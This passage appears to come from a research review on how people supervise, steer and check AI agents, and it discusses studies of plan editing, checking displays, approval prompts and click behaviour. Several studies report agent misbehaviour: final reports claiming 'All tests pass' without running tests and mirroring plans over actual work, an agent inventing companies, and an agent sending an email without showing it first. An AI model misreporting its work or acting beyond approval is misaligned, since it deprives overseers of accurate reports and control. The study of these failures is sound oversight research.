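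The plan matched the request, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem. To fix it, people had to remember a rule from the tutorial about how this agent turned text into actions, and split the second step in two. Only 10% to 13% of those who could edit ended up with both exchanges.

The other flaws were also easy to miss. The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, which was needed because the user had given only the last five digits. The repair plan's last step, sending the user the reservation number, seemed helpful, but the agent had no action for it and submitted the repair request a second time instead. Each plan read well but gave the agent faulty instructions. As Tankelevitch and colleagues would expect, a numbered list that appears to cover every requirement gives readers little reason to check it carefully.

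A flawless plan doesn't guarantee a correct result either. For Japan, the plan was to show the user several itineraries and ask them to choose one. Instead, the agent chose the first, although only the second fitted the request, and booked hotels to match. Across the whole experiment, 235 of the 717 attempts with a flawless plan failed, usually because the agent filled in a wrong detail or didn't produce a valid action. So even after a user approves a plan, the agent may do something different.

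This is why stepping in during execution helped with the Japan task. Of those who approved the actions, 22% to 23% got a correct result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who didn't. People could see the mistake at that point and correct it, though most still didn't. Approving the actions could not fix the currency task, because by then it was too late to add a step.

### When intervening does harm

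Editing also made correct plans worse. Plan quality fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on the three tasks that started with flawless plans, and rose only on the currency task. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and they deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. They may have assumed the plans needed fixing because they were given an editor and a bonus for good plans.

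The alarm task and the currency task show how this balances out. They are the only two where editing made a significant difference to the result. Combining the groups, editing raised the share of correct results on the currency task by about 11 points and lowered it on the alarm task by about 14. If p is the share of plans with a flaw like the currency one and all the others resemble the alarm plan, editing breaks even when:

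11.5 × p = 13.5 × (1 − p), which gives p = 54%

Two tasks are little evidence for such a figure, and people would probably edit more carefully with their own money at stake. But the calculation shows why the value of human control depends on how good the agent is. When an agent improves, people have fewer mistakes to fix, and their edits are more likely to spoil a good plan.

People who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who approved actions reported more effort. The researchers paid the group that did both for ten minutes more than the thirty they had expected the study to take. Intervening also made people less confident, but the calibration scores give no indication that they lost confidence mainly in the wrong results, which would have been a good sign. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 54% for those who only watched and 56%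 for those who had every form of control.

In both experiments, more control came with more effort. Zerhoudi and Granitzer's participants felt less control and less mental demand when they moved to an agent, and He and colleagues' participants worked harder when they had more control. There is no evidence from either experiment that these changes made people's trust follow the quality of the work more closely.

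GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer agent would not make most of these mistakes. The rule of one action per step was also specific to this system. But newer agents can still produce work that is convincing and wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents, including Google's Gemini Deep Research, documents written to support a false conclusion. The agents could adopt that conclusion in their reports, even though other models consistently classified the material as misleading when they checked it. Defences applied before and after the research reduced the problem but did not remove it. The experiment used planted documents and had no human readers, so it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use or how many people would notice.

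### Steering a research agent

Research agents usually run in a "fire-and-forget" mode (Yang and Weng, 2025, *ResearStudio*), so a user who sees a mistake can't correct it until the agent has finished. For example, a user who wants a Lisbon hotel without stairs and sees the agent reading about hostels has to wait for the report or start again.

In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that people can stop and redirect, and tested it with 15 frequent users of such tools. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The screen shows a running account of the agent's actions, a diagram of how its steps depend on each other, and the full text of what it has found. A user can select a sentence and ask where it came from, and a second agent works back through the earlier steps to find the evidence.

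The researchers give the example of a recruiter looking for Chinese founders among a group of start-ups. The agent begins by collecting names from scattered websites. The recruiter traces one of them, sees that the search is unsystematic, and tells the agent to find a complete list of the companies first. Later the recruiter notices a series of "page not found" errors, checks the names against the list and discovers that the agent has invented some companies. Someone who saw only the final report would have had neither clue. A beginner could watch the same screen and learn nothing from it, because the recruiter relied on knowing that a complete list probably existed and recognising what the errors meant.

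Participants in the study chose one of the researchers' prepared tasks, such as finding video games built around AI, and then explored a question of their own. They rated the system afterwards.

| Statement about the system | Average, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Shows clearly how the agent does its research | 4.80 |
| Allows flexible steering | 4.40 |
| Makes it easy to find one's way through the material | 4.27 |
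| Satisfaction with the collaboration | 4.33 |
| Satisfaction with the result | 4.47 |

One participant called the outcome "a result under my control rather than randomly opening a mystery box". Another gradually built up trust while working with the agent and felt confident that the final report was truthful. Some wanted still more control, such as a way to delete or directly edit earlier material, and several complained that tracing a claim took too long.

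These ratings are weak evidence of whether steering improves research. Pan and colleagues developed the system, gave participants a tour of all its features and then interviewed them about their ratings. People tend to be polite in that situation, and developers tend to choose tasks that suit their product. The study didn't include a second system, so participants who preferred this one to Gemini Deep Research were comparing it with their memory of Gemini. Pan and colleagues also tested the agent's accuracy on two standard sets of questions. It did about as well as leading research agents, but it worked without human help.

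Nobody scored the participants' reports, so we can't tell whether the person who came to trust the system was right to. The results of He and colleagues are a reason for caution, because their participants also took part in the work and still trusted wrong results. However, people in the currency task saw a tidy plan, while *InterDeepResearch* shows them sources and failed page visits, which are better evidence of a mistake. A fair test would give one group *InterDeepResearch* with its steering controls and another group the same agent without them, plant or record errors in both, and count how many errors reach the final report.

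*ResearStudio* let users pause a run, edit the plan and resume several months before Pan and colleagues presented what they call the first interactive system of its kind. *Cocoa* (2024) describes an older system in which people and an agent take turns planning and carrying out steps. Its participants liked editing the output of a single step instead of rewriting a whole prompt, and they used what one step had produced to revise the rest of the plan. Participants in He and colleagues' study could not do this, because they had to finish editing before they could see what any step would do. Some people using *Cocoa* still had reasons to prefer letting the agent run without stopping.

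### Actions people want to approve first

People may want more control over some of an agent's actions than over others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The description of the set-up doesn't include the name of the language model behind it. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like this one. Each did five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task from 1 to 5.

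| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to anyone first, and all 20 students commented on that. They trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule, and they wanted to be asked first significantly more than for any other task. The students apparently did the tasks in the order shown, and on the next one, the internship comparison, trust was back at 3.95, slightly above where it had started. The email therefore lowered their trust in the agent for that kind of task,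 but not for everything afterwards.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", which means thinking that the agent did the job competently but wishing it had asked permission first. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Eight students were similarly surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder, although the schedule was useful. This kind of regret rarely arises with a search engine or an assistant, because a bad answer has no effect until the user acts on it.

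The email also had the lowest rating for success, so the quality of the writing may explain some of the missing trust. The researchers argue that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They base this on the students being relaxed about the assignment, which had the highest stakes, but in that task the agent only recommended a file and submitted nothing. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways. An experiment would have to vary these differences separately to find out which one matters.

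Afterwards, 14 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 rated it riskier. They were comparing it with chatbots they remembered, since the study didn't include one. When asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews of the agent's actions and 13 chose stronger requests for confirmation.

An agent that asks for approval only before it sends, pays or deletes something would interrupt people much less than one that asks at every step. Pochampally and colleagues suggest letting users set such rules by type of action, as they do with phone permissions, but warn that people may choose carelessly if there are too many settings. The students never tried a version with a preview, so we don't know whether they would have read the email before approving it.

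## Experiments on checking an agent's work

Reviewing an agent's draft email or finished report protects users only if they can spot the mistakes. A reader can often check a sentence from a RAG assistant by opening one cited page. An agent's answer can be harder to check because it may depend on a dozen steps, on pages the user never saw and on choices the agent didn't mention.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined recordings of web agents doing 96 tasks, such as finding the cheapest flat for a student in Detroit. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They took an average of 12 steps and visited five pages per task, but a person checking the answer needed only about three of those steps and two of the pages. The rest were mostly dead ends, scrolling and failed attempts. The researchers spent about 20 hours picking out the useful steps, or 12 to 13 minutes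 per task. A list of links doesn't solve this problem, because a link may open a site's default page without the filters and sorting the agent used.

Unstated assumptions are harder still to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calculated how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. It consistently assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, so it ignored the prices for residents. On a similar task about a children's museum, it consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The aquarium's website had a box to tick for residents, while the museum listed all its prices on one page, and each time the agent chose the easier option. Checking the source pages would confirm the prices it used in both cases, but not that they were the right prices for the family.

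An agent's summary leaves out most of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,115 coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a final message with four claims, and the messages referred to about 9% of the actions on average. Any readable summary has to omit a lot, but some messages also included results that the log did not support, such as "All tests pass" when the agent had run no tests. When agents departed from their plans, the sequence of actions in their reports tended to be closer to the plan than to the actual work. A user who approved the plan may therefore recognize it in the report and assume that the agent followed it.

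In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated the most severe agent failures as the hardest to notice, so checking may be hardest where the consequences are worst. Experiments have mainly studied how people check an agent's work after it finishes. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance and watched agents work.

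### A reasonable process with a wrong result

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Together with the agent, they got a pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and the aquarium savings wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant believed a log entry that said the agent had put three items in the shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

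Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays with an agent running on GPT-4o: a flowchart of its main actions, a short text with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. Each of the 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the opening study, used all three displays and judged finished answers, some of which were wrong.

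| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The checklist looks best, but each display had its own three tasks, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to find. People also took over two minutes longer per answer with the checklist.

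Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But an agent can choose reasonable steps and still carry one out badly, just as the currency plan in He and colleagues' experiment looked complete but produced only half the transactions. Yet participants also needed the process to make sense of the answer. They went back to the agent's full record eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the text.

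### More confidence in wrong answers

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record. Clicking a requirement or assumption showed the matching step and a highlighted screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, in counterbalanced order. The agent ran on GPT-5, and half its answers in each set were wrong. Participants could also search the web themselves.

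People judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds overall, and from 271 to 230 seconds when people correctly identified a wrong answer. The abstract presents this as a reduction in the time spent finding errors, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

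The published percentages and averages are enough to calculate how many judgements of each kind people made. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Judgement | Ordinary display: number | Ordinary display: confidence | New display: number | New display: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | none |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
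| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |

People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the over-reliance rate stayed at 46%. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display.

With the new display, confidence rose most, by 1.2 points, when people accepted a wrong answer, and fell slightly when they accepted a right one. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a right answer were 1.4 points more confident than those who accepted a wrong one, so doubt was a useful reason to check again. This difference disappeared with the new display, so people's confidence no longer helped them tell which answers to recheck.

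The checklist may have caused some of this. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident" because of the tick. People also tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Confirming a sum may also make someone more confident in the prices that went into it, even if they haven't checked those prices.

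This evidence is suggestive at best. The confidence interval for the rise barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations), and it treats the 22 judgements as independent, although there were only 12 participants. The comparison also includes only the cases in which people made a mistake. Counterbalancing made the two displays comparable overall, but the people and tasks behind those 11 mistakes may have differed between the displays. An experiment that showed the same checklist with and without ticks could test the explanation directly.

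### Live pages instead of links

Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, a system that lets people check an agent's work by using the pages it used. A language model, GPT-5.4, selects the pages the answer depended on. HANSEL opens them as working web pages, restores the agent's search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one case, the agent had looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user could see the wrong place name, correct it on the page and get new results with the other filters still in place.

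Fourteen people from a university each checked eight of an agent's answers, four right and four wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and a standard display that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included a step-by-step record. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer, so when the agent was wrong, they had to notice the error and find the right answer.

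| Measure | Standard display | HANSEL | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, correctly completed tasks | 168 seconds | 130 seconds | under 0.001 |
| Effort, correctly completed tasks, 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 | 0.012 |
| Correct answers submitted | 75.0% | 82.1% | 0.29 |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% | not reported |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% | not reported |
| Confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 | under 0.001 |

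The time saving is well supported, and it was about the same when the researchers included tasks that people got wrong. The accuracy result is much less certain. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the standard display. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18 percentage points worse with HANSEL to 32 points better. Zhang and colleagues say higher confidence may be a risk, but they don't separately report how confident people were in their wrong answers, so it is unclear whether HANSEL has the same problem as the checklist.

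People saved time with HANSEL partly because they repeated less of the agent's search. With the standard display, they often redid the search in their own browser, and one participant reproduced the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. They stayed within the standard display for 2 of the 42 tasks they completed correctly, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. Repeating a search is slow, but it can turn up a page that the agent never visited. HANSEL starts from the pages the agent visited, and its language model missed about 14% of those the researchers had marked as relevant. Some participants used the pages as a starting point for their own checks, while others confirmed only that the agent had taken the expected actions.

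HANSEL makes one kind of omission obvious, which is an agent's failure to consult any source. One agent answered a question about bars near a Philadelphia museum from its model's training, so there was no evidence page to display. An empty screen is a clearer warning than a fluent answer, but it can't help when the agent visited several plausible pages and missed the best one.

Participants probably checked more carefully than they would at home, because a researcher was present and had asked them for correct answers.

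### Checks that could not reveal the mistake

People can do a lot of checking without testing the part that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's program was correct. In two others, it failed the tests the researchers supplied, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, a mistake the tests didn't catch. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

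They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The table shows how far their checks got.

| Stage of checking | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, the program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, people had to ask what could be wrong with this particular program. Even then, in five cases they got a result that revealed the error but did not see what it meant.

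Confidence was again a poor guide to whether people had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. These ratings averaged 4.14 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. People also spent longer on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 for those they didn't), but some of that time went into the repair. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate success from failure.

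### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure made people check the next program more carefully. When the program right after the failure had a silent defect, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (p = 0.046). This suggests that a failure makes people more alert for about one task, until the agent succeeds again.

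That interpretation is shaky, since only six people contributed to the 1 in 11. People also fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. If the extra alertness had just worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9%. The low figure may be partly chance, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

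The effect of feedback on people's own mistakes may have lasted longer. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91%), but the later checks more often led them to the defect. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant received the feedback. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17 and 4.09).

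Checks probably fail in information seeking the same way they did in programming. Suppose an agent tells the Lisbon traveller that a museum closes at eight. The traveller finds that closing time on the museum's website and feels reassured, but it applies only in summer and the trip is in October. Opening the website could reveal the mistake only if the traveller thought to ask about the season. Subject knowledge should help people think of such questions. In the programming tasks, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although there were only six or seven people in each group. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

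The percentages should not be applied to web research. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average depends on which defects the researchers chose. A failed test can also expose an error in code within seconds, whereas a wrong closing time in a travel plan may go unnoticed until the traveller finds the place closed.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

People can also supervise an agent while it works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on web pages with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it continue or stop it.

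Averaged across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising. Avoidance improved for ten designs, stayed at 100% for four and got worse for two. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, which would have to include the four that stayed the same.)

The agent itself accounts for some of the gain. In a separate test, Operator avoided 11 of the designs by itself and paused to ask the user about the other five. On those five, people avoided the manipulation an average of 33% of the time when working alone and 54% when supervising the agent. Supervision seems to have helped where the decision was left to the person, but people still fell for almost half of these manipulations. Some of the gain also came from people stopping the recording when the agent did something unexpected, which avoids the manipulation but leaves the task undone.

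But people saw less of the page when they supervised the agent. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone, though Tang and colleagues don't report testing this difference. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and 13 had to guess why it made its choices. For information seeking, missing the alternatives may matter more than the manipulation, because a person who watches an agent choose a hotel may never learn what else was available.

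### Whether better displays catch more errors

The experiments with the linked checklist and HANSEL were each too small to settle this alone, but their results can be combined. People dealt correctly with 30 of 52 wrong answers (58%) using the ordinary displays and 32 of 52 (62%) using the improved ones. HANSEL's standard was stricter, because people also had to supply the right answer. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 15 percentage points worse to 23 points better with the improved displays. These displays have not been shown to help people catch more errors, but they might still help by a useful amount.

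The evidence for speed is better, mainly because of HANSEL. Similarly, in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, a study of single AI answers, the passages and AI explanations that saved people time made no significant difference to their overall accuracy or confidence. Unlike those aids, agent displays also seem to raise confidence, perhaps because they show a whole process that looks orderly.

Saving time becomes more valuable as agents improve. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10 of 100 answers and people catch six of the errors with either display. Checking then takes about 47 minutes per error caught at 168 seconds per answer, and about 36 minutes at 130 seconds.

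Participants in both experiments had to check every answer, whereas users at home can skip checking. If 20% of users check an agent's work and they catch 58% of its errors, about 12% of all errors are caught. If a faster display led 40% of users to check, and they still caught 58% of the errors, the total would rise to about 23%. But if the same display made people so confident that they stopped sooner or checked less often, some or all of that gain would disappear. To test this, researchers would have to give people a faster display, let them accept answers unread, and count the errors that get through.

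## Field studies, interviews and records of everyday use

Outside the laboratory, people choose which tool to use, if any, and whether to check its answers. Interviews and records of everyday use cover these choices, along with real consequences and habits formed over months, all of which experiments mostly miss. But people who choose AI may already differ from those who don't, and may use it for different tasks, so it is harder to tell how the tool affects them.

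Sayeedi, Haque and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem on a small scale in *Rethinking Search*. They gave 12 students, most of them from a university in Dhaka, six academic tasks and grouped them by the tools they used. Students who used both Google and a GPT chatbot scored 90% on average, compared with 83% for those who used only the chatbot and 78% for those who used only Google. (It is unclear whether the chatbot searched the web.) Combining the tools may have helped, but careful students, who would do well with either tool, may also be more likely to use both. These three groups also had only four students in total, because the other eight belonged to a fourth group that switched freely.

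### Clicks when Google shows an AI summary

For *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits, less often than in most of the experiments on citations. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%).

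Pew identified the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so it may have misclassified some pages. A bigger problem is that Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. Only 8% of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten or more. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants a link, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may need only a sentence. People might therefore click less on pages with summaries even if they ignored the summaries.

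Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Pew data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, accounting for the length and form of each query and each person's general tendency to click. They found that clicks were still less likely when there was a summary. For short keyword queries, the odds of a click (clicks divided by non-clicks) were about half as high with a summary as without one. The gap was smaller for longer queries, and the published estimates imply that the odds were only about a quarter lower for a ten-word question. They don't claim that the summaries caused the difference, because people who type similar words can want different things.

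A field experiment gives better evidence about the cause. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States to use a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the links up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. In both groups, over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure. The table covers searches for which Google produced a summary, whether or not people saw it.

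| Measure | Summary shown | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, summary at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, summary lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The summaries reduced clicks by 38%. For searches that produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search), as expected if the extension changed nothing else. Schott and colleagues and Rolon-Merette and colleagues found no significant change in clicks in their laboratory studies, but Agarwal and Sen had far more data (70,132 searches in these two groups).

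Only summaries at the top of the page made a difference. This fits the idea that position explains part of the attention people give to AI text. However, the researchers did not vary the position themselves, and Google may put summaries lower on the page for certain kinds of question.

A third group of 295 people had every Google search redirected to AI Mode, Google's conversational assistant. They dropped out more often than the other groups, and many tried to get around the redirection with other browser extensions. Laboratory participants seldom have that option, so experiments may overestimate how readily people would accept an assistant as a complete replacement for search. Those who stayed clicked on even fewer websites, but they may have been the people who liked AI answers most.

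### What a missing click means

According to UCLA Anderson Review, as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website. That figure doesn't show that people accepted an AI answer in 68% of searches. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54% of searches ended without a click even after the extension had removed the summary. If summaries never lead anyone to click who otherwise wouldn't have, we can divide 100 searches that produce a summary as follows:

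Would end without a click anyway = 54

End without a click because of the summary = 72 − 54 = 18

Still lead to a click = 28

Over-reliance could account for some of the 18 searches that changed, but click records can't show how many. Someone who wants to know the capital of Australia has no reason to open a page if the summary correctly names Canberra. The click record would be the same for someone who accepted a summary with the wrong closing time for a museum.

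People who click on a result aren't necessarily checking the summary, either. In the other 28 searches, some people may have opened a page to verify the summary, while others may have scrolled past it. A person can also open a page and believe something false on it.

Agarwal and Sen's participants were about equally satisfied with search whether or not they saw summaries. The researchers conclude that summaries take visitors away from publishers without measurably benefiting users. Similar satisfaction doesn't show whether people relied on the summaries too much, because someone who never discovers a mistake has no reason to be dissatisfied. The questionnaire also covered two weeks of searching as a whole, so it could easily have missed a few seconds saved on some searches.

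In a later article, Agarwal and Sen add that people who clicked spent about the same amount of time on the websites in both groups, and left immediately about equally often. If summaries mainly replaced quick visits to look up a single fact, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. The similar times suggest that summaries also replaced some longer visits, in which people might have read more than the fact they came for.

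There is some evidence that the summaries reduced clicks more among people who were comfortable with AI tools. Agarwal and Sen asked about comfort before the experiment, so the answers can't be a reaction to what people saw during it, unlike Yazan and colleagues' trust ratings.

Click records would be more informative if combined with other measures. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) recorded people's behaviour on a search engine and asked them, in a box under each AI summary, how satisfied they were with it. This can separate people who didn't click because they were content from those who gave up. It can't identify people who were content with a wrong answer, and the question may make people read the summary more carefully.

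### Four weeks at a finance ministry

Click records rarely show what people do with an answer afterwards. Sobha (2024) studied this at the Dutch Ministry of Finance for a master's thesis, *Evaluating the Efficacy and User Reliance on RAG Model Outputs*. Staff summarised or compared policy documents in at least 500 words. Four worked by hand, and five used a RAG assistant that Sobha built on GPT-3.5. These five could keep asking until they got a draft they liked, and then edit it. Four other colleagues rated the results from 1 to 7.

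| Average rating, five pairs of texts | By hand | With the assistant | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.34 |
| Structure | 5.4 | 6.6 | 0.24 |
| Spelling and grammar | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.37 |
| Overall satisfaction | 6.0 | 4.6 | 0.31 |

The thesis concludes that work done with the assistant was not as good as the experts' own. The assisted work was rated lower for completeness and overall satisfaction, but with only five pairs of texts, none of the differences was significant.

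Sobha measured reliance by how little people changed the assistant's draft. The five people with the assistant did their tasks in April and repeated them four weeks later, producing six texts each time. Their edits fell from about 6% of the draft's length to 1% (p = 0.035). The average session also shortened from 40 minutes to 13, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

Sobha interprets this as reliance growing with experience. That is plausible, but people were repeating the same task on the same document, so they already knew what it contained and which requests had worked. They may also have been bored, or have corrected the text by asking the assistant for changes, which would not count as editing. The number of messages rose slightly, from 13 to 16, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Nobody repeated a task by hand for comparison.

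The measure also doesn't show whether the text people accepted was wrong. One expert found a summary broadly correct but said that "it is precisely the details which make me distrustful". Several said the assistant saved time but that the work still needed a person. People in the study accepted drafts almost whole while doubting the system, but five people are too few to show how common this is.

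### How much freedom people give agents

The companies that sell agents hold most of the large records of how people use them, and each company decides what to publish about its own product. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it can show a wide range of users but can't be used to track one person's habits for long.

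Another Anthropic analysis compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a third-party summary, puts the share above 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. It also reports that the rate of interruptions rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. People who approve each action have little reason to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may therefore be supervising differently, not just paying less attention.

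However, the share of sessions without approvals could double without anyone changing their habits if users who skip approvals are more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always skip approvals and the other 80 never do. If 16 of the 20 reach 750 sessions but only 24 of the 80 do, the share rises from 20% among new users to 40% among experienced ones (16 of 40). The agent also improved over time, which would be a good reason to give it more freedom.

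Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful person could approve 99.9% of them.

A test with known dangers is more informative. A research company working for Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment. In each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. 143 people (13.6%) refused it, so the over-reliance rate was 86%. About 17% refused when the command came early, but about 5% did so after 50 or more requests.

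This result suggests that people pay less attention after repeated requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may simply click faster. The testers also had none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

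There is less evidence on browser agents, which are closer to everyday information seeking. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a study by the search company Perplexity of its own browser agent, Comet. The study found that people mostly used Comet in knowledge-intensive occupations. This is some evidence of who uses Comet, but not of whether they check its work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside review of agents, describes Comet as working by itself once it starts, whereas ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive actions. If Comet's users approve fewer actions, the reason may be this design rather than greater trust.

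OpenAI's study of its Codex agent, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), covers individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. It presents the staff as a glimpse of future use because they face few obstacles to adoption. They also share advice about what AI can do and can use it without limit, advantages that someone planning a trip does not have.

### Rules of thumb for supervising agents

Usage records show that someone approved a plan, but seldom why. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked for the researchers' own employer, Microsoft. The developers seldom watched an agent while it worked. They split projects into small tasks that it could finish quickly, and then reviewed the result. Because they couldn't review everything closely, they used rules of thumb:

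- A good plan means the agent probably did good work.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the output is enough to notice a problem.
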